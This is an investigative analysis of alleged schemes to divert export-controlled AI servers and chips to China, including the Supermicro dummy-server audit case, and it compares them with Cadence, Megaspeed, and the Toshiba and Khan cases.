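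The company planned a more rigorous audit for August 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers had gone to China. The defendants therefore filled Company-1's warehouses with dummies, which were non-working replicas of Supermicro's servers in Supermicro's boxes. The Justice Department says there were thousands of them, while Gerut writes of hundreds. The larger figure fits better with the message Sun sent Liaw afterwards, reporting that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses.

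Sun had written that the staging would need about 100 people, including forklift operators, along with meals and a "20-person shuttle bus" between the hotel and the warehouse. Hiring so many people was risky because any of them might later describe what they had unpacked.

The Supermicro compliance employee assigned to the audit may not have seen any of the staging. Prosecutors allege that the employee was off site at the time, "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense. If so, it is unclear why the defendants prepared so elaborately. They may have wanted the dummies for photographs, or in case the employee turned up. Gerut's account doesn't make clear who counted the 2,107 units, or whether the employee had agreed to stay away or had only accepted an invitation.

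The use of warehouses should also have prompted questions. Company-1 had supposedly bought the servers to use them and had produced leases showing it had data centre space for them, yet the auditors were going to find a large number still in boxes. A customer might store servers while it finishes a building, but new chips replace old ones quickly, so a company loses money by leaving that much expensive equipment idle. Warehouses suited the defendants better than data centres because a boxed replica has to look like a server but doesn't have to work.

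Liaw replied to Sun's report, "That's spectacular!" Within days, according to the indictment, he was placing new orders.

### The Commerce Department's inspection

In December 2025 BIS sent an officer to conduct a post-shipment verification. To prepare for the visit, Sun and a person prosecutors call Broker-1 allegedly unboxed some of the August dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded the work, and the Justice Department published stills from the footage when it announced the charges.

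The care they took with the stickers suggests they expected the officer to compare serial numbers with the sales records. That comparison can show that the right label is in the right warehouse, but the officer could have confirmed that the machine behind the label was real only by opening it or switching it on.

Sun also allegedly met the officer in person, introduced himself as "Michael", said he worked for Company-1's law firm, and answered questions about the servers. The role was clever because someone from a law firm can plausibly speak for a client without knowing the technical details. It was also riskier than anything in the August audit, because lying to a federal officer is itself a crime.

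It is unclear whether the officer believed him. The Justice Department describes the staging only as an attempt to pass the inspection. Supermicro's chief executive went further, writing in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026) that the schemes had "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team". He had no obvious way of knowing what the officer thought, and his version makes Supermicro's failure look more excusable by implying that the government made the same mistake. Prosecutors filed the indictment on 17 March 2026, about three months after the inspection.

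### What Sun admitted

Sun entered his plea in Manhattan on 8 October 2026, and a court filing made it public the next day. AsiaOne lists four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The March indictment charged him with only the first three. MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* cites newly unsealed court documents.

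Because a conspiracy needs at least two people, Sun has admitted that he agreed with someone else to break the export rules, so the evidence of a scheme is no longer limited to the prosecutors' allegations. But a guilty plea admits the elements of each offence, not necessarily every claim in the indictment. The news reports do not quote what Sun told the judge, so it is unclear whether he accepted the $2.5 billion figure or the account of the hair dryer, or whether he named Liaw as a co-conspirator. The reports also do not identify the acts behind the obstruction count. The December inspection is the obvious candidate, but the count could concern a later event.

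Constantin reports that Sun pleaded guilty as part of a deal with prosecutors, and that the court will sentence him in September 2027, six months after Liaw's trial is due to begin. American courts often delay sentencing for a defendant who may testify against others, so Sun could become a witness, though neither Constantin nor AsiaOne mentions any agreement to testify. If he does, Liaw's lawyers will no doubt point out that he has a strong reason to please the prosecutors.

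### Liaw's defence

Liaw, who denies the charges, was released on bail after his arrest, as Scannell reported for CNN. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed at a June hearing that a federal grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro. The lawyer argued that the subpoena could produce documents important to the defence.

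The outcome of the trial will probably depend on what Liaw knew. His job was to win business, and Company-1 was a large customer, so his eagerness to ship proves little. "That's spectacular!" could have expressed relief that a good customer had passed its audit.

Two other exchanges are harder to explain. In March 2025 the executive at Company-1 sent Liaw a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw tried to calm him and kept asking about orders. That August one of the brokers sent Liaw a Justice Department press release about more arrests for chip smuggling, and he replied with a string of sobbing emojis. An honest seller might have found both messages alarming, since a customer with nothing to hide has less reason to worry about other people's arrests. Still, a jury could read the first message as nervousness about closer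 scrutiny of the whole trade, and the meaning of the emojis is uncertain.

The most damaging allegation is that the defendants discussed with the brokers and Company-1 where in China the servers should go. If prosecutors can produce such messages from Liaw himself, the innocent readings of his other texts will hardly matter. But the Justice Department quoted none of these discussions in its announcement and attributed them to the defendants as a group, so Liaw could argue that Chang and Sun arranged the Chinese deliveries without telling him.

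### Supermicro's claim to be a victim

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, and Liang's letter presents the company as a victim. The indictment gives that claim some support, because it describes a compliance team that asked questions and was lied to. But Supermicro also received the revenue, and BIS can hold a company liable for what a single employee knew. The employee in this case, Liaw, was a founder and director, so if he knew where the servers were going, the company can't easily say that only a rogue salesman knew.

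The board opened its own inquiry in April 2026. Two directors, Scott Angel and Tally Liu, led it. Fortune (2026) describes Angel as the board's newest member, and Liu chaired the audit committee. They hired the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, which brought in the consultants AlixPartners to examine the accounts. Supermicro (2026) announced the results on 20 August.

The inquiry found no evidence that any "current member of senior management" had known about the alleged scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw or anyone else who had already left. The inquiry also did not find that Supermicro had "directly sold" controlled products to "known restricted parties or locations". Any sales to China through Company-1 would have been indirect, with the real buyers hidden, so this finding could be correct even if every allegation in the indictment is true. Gerut's summary, that the inquiry found no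 evidence of sales to banned companies or individuals, omits the words "directly" and "known" and makes the result sound stronger than it was. Supermicro did not say whether its investigators thought Company-1's servers had gone to China.

The company also said that its compliance personnel had "acted in good faith, with the support of management". That is consistent with the allegation that they put holds on shipments, but less consistent with the allegation that Liaw, then part of senior management, pressed them to release the servers. It also doesn't explain the "friendly" auditor or the absent compliance worker. Supermicro disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development, and dismissed some of them, for breaking company policy or its code of conduct, but mentioned no action against compliance or audit staff. Perhaps the investigators found the allegations about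 the auditor and the compliance worker unconvincing, or both had already left.

It is also unclear how widely the investigators looked. They reviewed the transactions in the indictment and those of "a selection" of other customers who bought restricted products, but Supermicro did not say how many customers they selected or how they chose them. Board member Susie Giordano had led an earlier review in 2024, after EY resigned, that covered 11 export transactions. Gerut reports that it found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion. If the indictment is right, the scheme was under way at the time. The review may have missed Company-1 altogether, or it may have looked at an order from Company-1 and accepted the paperwork.

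Supermicro had already pleaded guilty, in 2006, to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. On six occasions between 2001 and 2003, its servers and components had gone to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. BIS charged the company with selling goods while knowing that a violation would occur, and with wrongly declaring that the exports needed no licence. Officials said that its senior director of strategic sales had known of the embargo, or had reason to, but they accused none of the founders.

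That case led Supermicro to set up an in-house export control programme, so the company had known for almost twenty years that a distributor in a permitted country might pass its products on and that its own sales staff might know about it. The case is not evidence that Liaw did what prosecutors now allege.

Other investigations continued after the board's inquiry ended. The grand jury had subpoenaed documents about Liaw and others named in the indictment, and the Securities and Exchange Commission had asked for records about customers, including the one at the centre of the case. In July Taiwanese authorities detained four Supermicro employees to question them about sales to a technology company. The following month Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a separate case, two of them from Supermicro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Supermicro's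 August announcement said that the company was cooperating with continuing investigations, but mentioned neither the subpoena nor the detentions. Mark Newman, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told Gerut that the company's message amounted to "nothing to see here", but that more detail about the indictment might still come out.

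## Other AI chip and design-software cases, and which of them needed an insider

Prosecutors say people inside Supermicro helped get its servers to China. In most of the other AI chip cases, they have accused only buyers, brokers and exporters who worked outside the manufacturer. The table lists these cases and the case of Cadence Design Systems, a software company that admitted its employees took part in illegal sales. The values measure different things, since some include failed attempts and the Tampa figure counts payments from China.

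| Case | Date made public | Value | False statement | Route | Insider's role | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | July 2025 | $45.3 million | Military university named as "CSCC" | Sales through Cadence's Chinese subsidiary | Some of the subsidiary's staff knew who the customer was | Company agreed to plead guilty |
| Los Angeles | 2025 | – | Malaysia or Singapore as the destination | Through those countries to China | None alleged | Charges |
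| Tampa | November 2025 | $3.89 million in payments | Real-estate company as the buyer, fake contracts | Through Malaysia and Thailand to China | None alleged | One guilty plea reported in December 2026 |
| Houston | December 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempts | False goods and recipients; "SANDKYAN" labels (alleged) | US warehouses to China and Hong Kong | None alleged at the manufacturer | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; charges against Gong and Yuan |
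| Zheng, Kelly and English | March 2026 | $170 million for the first order, never completed | Thai companies as the end users | Planned through Thailand to China | None alleged | Charges |
| Taiwan | August 2026 | 130 servers, of which 74 allegedly reached China | – | Through Japan, Indonesia and Hong Kong | An Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees among the accused | Charges against nine people |
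| Greg Lui | October 2026 | More than $300 million | False export paperwork | Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur to China | Owned the exporting company | Charges |
| Singapore (Li Ming) | By November 2026 | – | Fraud | – | None alleged | Charges |

### Buying without help from the manufacturer

In the Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, reports that Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and labelled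 them "adapter modules" and "computer servers". A US attorney described Hao Global as a shell company with virtually no assets, but it and Hsu received more than $50 million from China.

According to CyberScoop's account of the plea agreement, the company sold $160 million worth of chips to Chinese businesses. The Justice Department's figure includes attempted exports, so fewer chips may have arrived.

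The "SANDKYAN" labels come from the separate, unproven charge against Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York. Prosecutors allege that Gong's associates obtained Nvidia chips through straw purchasers, who claimed that the customers were in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Gong's workers at several American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with ones naming SANDKYAN, a company that did not exist, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

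This deception was easier than Toshiba Machine's because a false label on a chip only has to satisfy a customs officer, who probably won't check beyond the label.

The third man charged in the Houston investigation, Benlin Yuan, ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. He allegedly helped a Hong Kong logistics company recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips, and agreed that they should not say the goods were going to China. After American officers detained some of the goods, he allegedly discussed making up a story to get them released. Prosecutors have not said that Yuan worked for the chips' manufacturer or used his position to get an order past its checks.

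The Tampa scheme was much smaller. Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li ran Janford Realtor, which Dennis says collected $3.89 million from China for Nvidia chips. The group exported 400 A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand before agents stopped a shipment of 50 H200s. Prosecutors say Janford had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). A real estate company seeking hundreds of AI chips closely resembles an example in BIS's list of red flags, a bakery that orders lasers, yet the group still got its chips. *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (Axelbank, 2026) reports that a Tampa man has admitted federal export violations in the case.

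According to EconoTimes, the papers in the Los Angeles case listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and looked valid when the goods left, because neither country required a licence at the time. EconoTimes does not name the defendants or give the value of the goods, and its description would also fit the later case against Greg Lui.

Lui owns a technology company in the San Gabriel Valley, near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announces a three-count indictment and quotes a prosecutor who alleges that he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the servers to the Chinese government. Dennis identifies the company as Earthmade Computer and says that $176 million moved through wire payments.

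Lui is harder to classify than the others. He owned the exporting company, so he was literally an insider, and if the charges are true, he was responsible for the export papers. But he did not have to deceive an employer. Whoever supplied the servers may have asked him questions, and prosecutors announced no charges against anyone at the supplier. The comparison of insiders with outsiders therefore depends partly on how Lui is classified.

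### An order that the seller questioned

The case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English gives a better idea of what a manufacturer's checks can do when no insider is working against them. The three men allegedly began looking in May 2023 for servers to send to China through Thailand. This account comes from criminal complaints summarised in the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial*, and no court has tested it.

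In October 2023, English ordered 750 servers from a Californian hardware company for about $170 million, supposedly for a Thai firm. 600 of them contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. He signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going there, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

With a compliance review approaching, English made the mistake of asking the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to the email discussion. The seller replied that Zheng's company was in China, and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai buyer among the recipients. In February the chip's manufacturer separately tried to verify the end user in Thailand and failed. The sale did not go through.

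English tried again in April, with a different Thai company, an order for 500 servers and another signed certificate. That sale failed too.

The messages that investigators obtained are some of the main evidence in the complaints, and they suggest that the men knew they needed to look legitimate. When Kelly said the seller wanted details of the company's customers and revenue, English replied that he had faked them weeks earlier. Kelly later drafted a message to recruit a "pass through partner" for Chinese customers, and Zheng told him to remove every reference to China. Zheng allegedly added that nobody could use talk as evidence against them.

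### How Cadence sold to a university under another name

Cadence, based in San Jose, makes the software and hardware that engineers use to design chips, known as electronic design automation tools. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls by supplying China's National University of Defense Technology, and to pay more than $140 million. The Justice Department says the university is under the leadership of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. In February 2015 the Commerce Department had added the university to its Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, because the university had used American components to build supercomputers.

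After the listing, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university under its other name, Central South CAD Center (CSCC). Free Malaysia Today's *Cadence to plead guilty and pay US$140mil to US for China sales* (2025) cites court papers saying that certain employees of the subsidiary helped with this business although they knew that CSCC was the restricted university. *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities as U.S. Semiconductor Design Company Agrees*, a law firm's analysis by Duffy, Lenzner and colleagues, says that the criminal and civil settlements both centre on intentional misconduct by "a few employees" there. The company's plea is therefore strong evidence against some of the subsidiary's staff, but it does not establish that managers in San Jose knew.

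The alias worked because companies usually start screening a customer by comparing its name with the government's lists. In 2015 the list named the university but not CSCC, so a search for CSCC would have found nothing. The government added more of the university's aliases and addresses in 2019 and 2022, and CSCC was among them. A name check should have stopped Cadence's last sales to CSCC if the alias was added in 2019, but would have caught none of the sales if it was added in 2022.

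Before the listing included CSCC, a compliance officer could have made the connection only by asking what CSCC was and who ran it. The obvious people to ask were the sales staff in China, some of whom already knew. An outsider using a false name would have depended on nobody in the local office recognising the customer.

Supermicro's alleged customer was a pass-through company, but CSCC, the declared buyer, was the same organisation as the real user, so nobody had to repack the goods or send them on. A government officer visiting CSCC might well have found the tools in the declared location, and would have uncovered the lie only by working out who the premises belonged to.

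Press reports of the plea counted at least 56 exports to CSCC between 2015 and 2020. The Justice Department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025) gives at least 59, ending in September 2020, when Cadence stopped its subsidiary's dealings with CSCC because of the link to the university. By then someone at Cadence had evidently worked out who the customer was, or taken the evidence seriously. But transfers of design tools to Phytium Technology, a chip company closely associated with the university, continued until 2021 without the required licences. Kharon puts the sales in the case at $45.3 million.

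Taiwan's August 2026 indictment also accuses insiders, but nobody has admitted the conduct. Prosecutors in Keelung say that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips entered China, according to EconoTimes. Nvidia and Supermicro staff are among the defendants, so inside help is likely if the charges are true, but the scheme might have worked without them.

### What is known about Megaspeed

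Megaspeed is a Singapore company that runs data centres in South-east Asia. According to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026), it grew in three years from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business into one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips. Trade records show that it bought more than $4 billion worth of chips and equipment from Nvidia. Such rapid growth is a reason to check a customer carefully, but plenty of legitimate AI companies have also grown fast.

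The most serious allegation came on 8 December 2026, when the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) added Shuwei Sam Shao to the case against Liaw and Chang and alleged that the defendants had diverted servers to China partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Shao allegedly financed the purchases, arranged the onward shipments and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. International Business Times' *Smuggling of Nvidia Chips by Megaspeed Puts U.S. Export Controls Under New* (2026) reports that another defendant introduced him at a meeting as Megaspeed's chief financial officer. According to The Korea Times, prosecutors say that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military and that one of Shao's companies develops parts for missile and radar systems.

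Prosecutors have charged neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia, and Shao is a fugitive. Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, says the indictment appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had already put the company on its trade blacklist on 23 November. A blacklisting restricts future sales but does not prove a past offence. A trial may establish more, since EconoTimes reports that Willy Sun's plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask.

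Serial numbers also link restricted chips to people close to the company. The New York Times examined filings in which Chinese firms had pledged servers as security for loans, and matched the servers' serial numbers with records on the manufacturers' websites. According to its report, published in The Straits Times as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), nearly 400 servers had gone to three companies with ties to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, and her family. Most contained H100 or H200 chips, and 28 contained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China.

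Many of the filings predate the December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales, so that decision cannot explain the machines in them. But the serial numbers show only what the machines were and who had them, not that Megaspeed bought them or sent them to China. Supermicro, which made some of the machines, said it did no business with the three companies. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese maker of others, said it was looking into the matter.

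Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed later hired an American law firm to count its chips. A full count would be better evidence than site visits, but the people counting would need to open the machines, because the Supermicro case involved replica servers.

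Singapore's home affairs ministry found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences involving false declarations about the servers, but barred her from returning because she had given inaccurate information about her role at Megaspeed. Other investigations continue. Singapore has also charged Li Ming, a Chinese national, in a separate fraud case. ReporterWorld's *Nvidia chip network* (2026) says that the Wall Street Journal has linked Li to Megaspeed and to a group of firms that allegedly supplied Chinese customers with computing capacity. This reported link does not establish that Megaspeed took part in the alleged fraud.

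### Jensen Huang's testimony

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, quotes him as saying so "regretfully". Senators were pressing him about Nvidia's earlier statements that it had found no evidence of diversion, and he denied that those statements were lies.

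Huang (2026) wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to buyers it thought were sending them to China or would do so. This denial of knowing involvement could be true even if some customers were diverting chips, as long as Nvidia did not believe it at the time. He also wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was sending restricted chips to China.

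Yet Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), Huang said that Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers still in their boxes, and that Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-ship list. Huang also said he first learned in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips. Nvidia nevertheless maintained that it had "thoroughly investigated and debunked" the claims that year.

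These positions are hard to reconcile, but a company can stop supplying a customer on suspicion and later decide the suspicion was wrong. Still, if Nvidia never saw inside the boxes, "debunked" was too strong a word. CNA's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026) reports that Teter has also said Megaspeed raised no red flags during Nvidia's customer review. He may have meant the checks before the first sales, which would reveal little about what happened later.

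Huang has admitted an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. American intelligence officials believe she passed information to China's Ministry of State Security, and Beijing has dismissed the espionage allegations. Huang says he never gave her confidential information and did not think she was a spy. The relationship gives investigators a reason to ask whether Megaspeed had help inside Nvidia, but the December charges do not accuse Huang or Nvidia of taking part in the alleged scheme.

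Not every Chinese use of Nvidia chips involves smuggling. A Chinese company can, for example, rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia and use it over the internet, while the chips stay at the location declared in the export papers. Such rental can be lawful, although the American rule that took effect in November 2026 now covers some remote use. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, mentioned remote access alongside smuggling in his opening statement. Evidence that Megaspeed had Chinese customers would therefore not show that it sent them chips. The December indictment alleges physical shipments, which are a more serious matter than remote use.

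### Do insiders make larger diversions possible?

The largest alleged diversion in these cases involved insiders. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of Supermicro servers went to China in about three weeks, compared with more than $300 million in the Lui case and at least $160 million, including attempts, in the Houston case. The Tampa case was far smaller.

But the other insider cases do not fit a simple pattern. Cadence's staff helped to sell $45.3 million of tools over more than five years, less than a third of the Houston total. Taiwan's case may be smaller still. At the average price of the servers English ordered in 2023, about $227,000, the 74 servers that allegedly reached China in the Taiwan case would be worth about $17 million. B300 servers are newer and probably cost more, but they would have to cost several times as much for the case to approach the Houston total.

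The insiders had a clearer advantage in speed. The Houston case averaged about $20 million a month, while the Supermicro case involved more than $500 million in less than a month. Part of that gap arises because the Supermicro figure covers only the weeks around a regulatory deadline. Even so, it is hard to see how Hsu could have moved goods that quickly through a shell company and a supplier in North Carolina.

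The Supermicro and Zheng cases are a closer comparison because both allegedly began with a large order, a South-east Asian company posing as the end user, and false papers. In the Zheng case, the people who had to answer the seller's questions had no influence over its staff, and both of their orders failed. At Supermicro, a founder and a manager allegedly helped answer the compliance team's questions and then pressed it to release the shipments. This contrast is the best evidence that an insider can make a large direct order possible.

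This comparison still rests on only two cases, and they differ in other ways. English revealed his plan by bringing a man with a Chinese company into the conversation. Supermicro's customer, if Bloomberg's sources identified it correctly, was also a more convincing front. A more careful outsider with a better front company might have succeeded.

The Houston and Tampa groups apparently had less need of an insider because they could buy chips through intermediaries, in which case the manufacturer's compliance team may never see the final customer. Lui may have had a similar advantage, as well as control of the exporter. If he counts as an outsider, outsiders have allegedly come within a factor of two of the Supermicro figure. Counting him as an insider makes Houston the largest successful case without one, and the difference in value then looks much greater.

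These cases are too few to settle the question, even if every charge proves true, and they include only the schemes that investigators found. If insiders are good at preventing discovery, the most successful inside jobs are missing from the comparison. Large orders may also attract more attention than small ones, which would make the detected cases bigger than the typical scheme. Investigators who catch a broker might never learn that an employee helped, so some cases without a known insider could have had one.

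The causation could also run the other way, with insiders appearing in the largest schemes partly because those schemes were already large. A buyer who wants $500 million worth of servers has more reason to recruit a senior employee than one who wants 50 chips, and can offer that employee more. Megaspeed might eventually be a useful test, because it bought on a scale that matches or exceeds anything in the Supermicro case. But the December indictment ties at least some of its orders to Liaw, and nobody has yet shown how many of its other chips, if any, left the places where it said they were.

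## How much was diverted and what it did for the buyers

Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union eight propeller-milling machines, but people still disagree about what the machines did for the Soviet navy. In the Khan case, inspectors later counted much of what Libya had received and found that Libya had barely used it. With AI chips, nobody even knows how many reached China.

### Did the milling machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

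Wrubel cites a Pentagon official's estimate that the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years. The official thought the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare over the next fifteen to twenty years to make up for it. Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that NATO specialists could once hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away, but only from 10 miles after the sale.

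Other estimates from 1987 were much lower. One press report that Wrubel cites put the cost of modifying American detection equipment at more than $10 billion. A New York Times investigation summarised by Tech Monitor put the cost of developing new sensors at $1 billion. The estimates differ partly because they cover different work, but all of them measure the cost of responding to quieter submarines, regardless of what made them quieter. The full cost can be attributed to Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg only if Soviet submarines would otherwise have stayed noisy.

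The delivery dates suggest that the Soviet Union could build quieter submarines without Toshiba's machines. The first nine-axis machine left Japan no earlier than December 1982, but National Security Journal's *Russia's Victor III-Class Submarine Has a Message for the U.S. Navy* dates the Victor III, an attack submarine whose quietness shocked the US Navy, to the late 1970s. Its original propellers can't have come from these machines. Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Sales and the Soviets*, which argues that the machines did help, cites a Defense Department estimate that the Soviet Union could have been using the technology in 1981. Since none of the nine-axis machines had shipped by then, that date must refer to other equipment or be wrong.

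The Akula class is a better candidate. The National Interest's *Russia's Akula-Class Submarines Were Stealth Sharks (Thanks to Japan)* dates the class to 1985 and links it to the Toshiba sale. The timing is tight but possible, because a shipyard can fit a propeller near the end of construction or put a new one on an older submarine. But Soviet designers must have designed most of the Akula years earlier, and a submarine's machinery and hull also make noise. Even Wrubel, who considers the sale very harmful, lists the Akula among the advances the Soviet Union made on its own.

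The Los Angeles Times reported in 1988 that American officials had made conflicting statements about whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale. According to Wrubel, officials first thought that the nine-axis machines made submarine propellers, then decided that the smaller five-axis machines did and that the nine-axis ones made propellers for aircraft carriers. If the second view is right, the machines that made submarine propellers arrived only in 1984.

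Toshiba's defenders pointed to the French milling machines already at the Baltic shipyard. In response, an American government source told the Los Angeles Times that the submarines had started to get silent "only after the Toshiba stuff went in". This may be true of the newest submarines, for which the French machines may not have been good enough, but it is hard to reconcile with the Victor III.

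Espionage is the main rival explanation. John Walker of the US Navy and the spy ring he recruited sold secrets to Moscow for nearly twenty years, and The National Interest's *Russia's Victor III* presents the Victor III class as an example of what the Soviet navy gained. Wrubel says the ring revealed that the Americans were tracking Soviet submarines by their propeller noise, and that this discovery sent Soviet buyers looking for better machine tools. The spying and the purchase could both have contributed, but engineers who knew about the noise would have tried to reduce it even without the new tools.

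The Naval Submarine League's *Innovation in the U.S. Navy's Silent Cold War Struggle with Soviet Submarine* summarises the historian Owen Cote as saying that Soviet submarines reached "acoustic parity" between 1980 and 1990. That decade began before the machines arrived and is too long to settle an argument about two or three years.

Both governments had reasons to skew their assessments of the damage. *The Toshiba Case* says that few analytic questions had put the CIA under as much public and political pressure. Business leaders in Tokyo thought the Pentagon had inflated the threat, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Was Toshiba Flap a U.S. Bid to Horn In on Fighter Deal?* But Japan's ambassador said his government would help develop new detection technology to counter the effects of the sale. He was pleading with Congress not to ban Toshiba's products, so his offer is weak evidence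 that the sale did damage.

Based on the dates, the machines could have helped a Soviet shipyard make good propellers faster and more consistently from about 1984. The dates don't support the claim that the sale started the quieting of Soviet submarines, and the estimate of seven to ten years seems too high because the Soviet Union already had the Victor III and the French machines.

### What Libya, Iran and North Korea received from Khan

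Libya's purchases are the best known, because it gave up its weapons programme in December 2003 and let the IAEA examine what it had bought. The agency reported that Libya received 20 complete centrifuges of Pakistan's first type, the P-1, in 1997, along with most of the parts for another 200. In 2000 Libya received two samples of the more advanced P-2, and it then ordered 10,000. By the end of 2003 it had many P-2 parts but not the rotors, the part that spins. The network had also supplied documents on the design of a nuclear weapon.

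Libya depended on the network for almost everything but got very little use out of what it received. It tested some P-1 centrifuges and began connecting them in small groups, but told the IAEA that it had enriched no uranium and had never acted on the weapon documents. It also had nearly two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. If all of it was natural uranium, it contained about 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, which is less than half the 25 kilograms that the IAEA uses as its threshold for one weapon. The danger came from Libya's unfinished order for 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, which in a working plant could have produced material for several bombs a year.

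Iran received less equipment but did far more with it. It told the IAEA that it had obtained drawings and sample parts for the P-1 centrifuge in 1987, and a second set of drawings with parts for 500 centrifuges in the mid-1990s. It also received drawings of the P-2. Iran complained that many of the parts were of poor quality. By 2015 it had nearly 20,000 centrifuges, most of them an Iranian version of the P-1. The imported parts could have been enough for only a few percent of that total.

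The design was therefore worth much more to Iran than the parts. Iran had started its own enrichment research in 1985, before the first deal, and might eventually have developed a centrifuge or found another supplier. Any estimate of how many years Khan saved it is a guess.

North Korea is the hardest case to measure, because it expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002 and the agency has never been able to count what the country received. The most specific figure comes from Musharraf's 2006 memoir, which says Khan sent nearly two dozen centrifuges of both types. Musharraf had an interest in blaming Khan but no obvious reason to exaggerate the number. Two dozen centrifuges are far too few for a plant but enough to copy. In November 2010, North Korean officials showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall that they said held 2,000 centrifuges.

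North Korea made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 2006, in its own reactor, so it did not need Khan for its first bomb. Enrichment gave it a second way to make bomb material, in buildings that are easier to hide than a reactor.

### How many AI chips reached China?

Public records document only a tiny part of the trade in AI chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. C4ADS said its figures almost certainly understate the trade, and prosecutors allege that the Supermicro defendants moved more than thirty times as much in about three weeks.

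Researchers therefore extrapolate from known cases. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The study's publisher, a Washington think tank called the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had guessed in an earlier paper that the number for 2023 would probably be in the hundreds (CNAS, 2023).

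The 2025 estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times, each time drawing the unknown quantities at random from ranges the researchers consider plausible. The spread of the results gives the range of the estimate. The CNAS model covers two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers outside China and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large numbers of chips directly from server builders or chip makers, and send some of them on.

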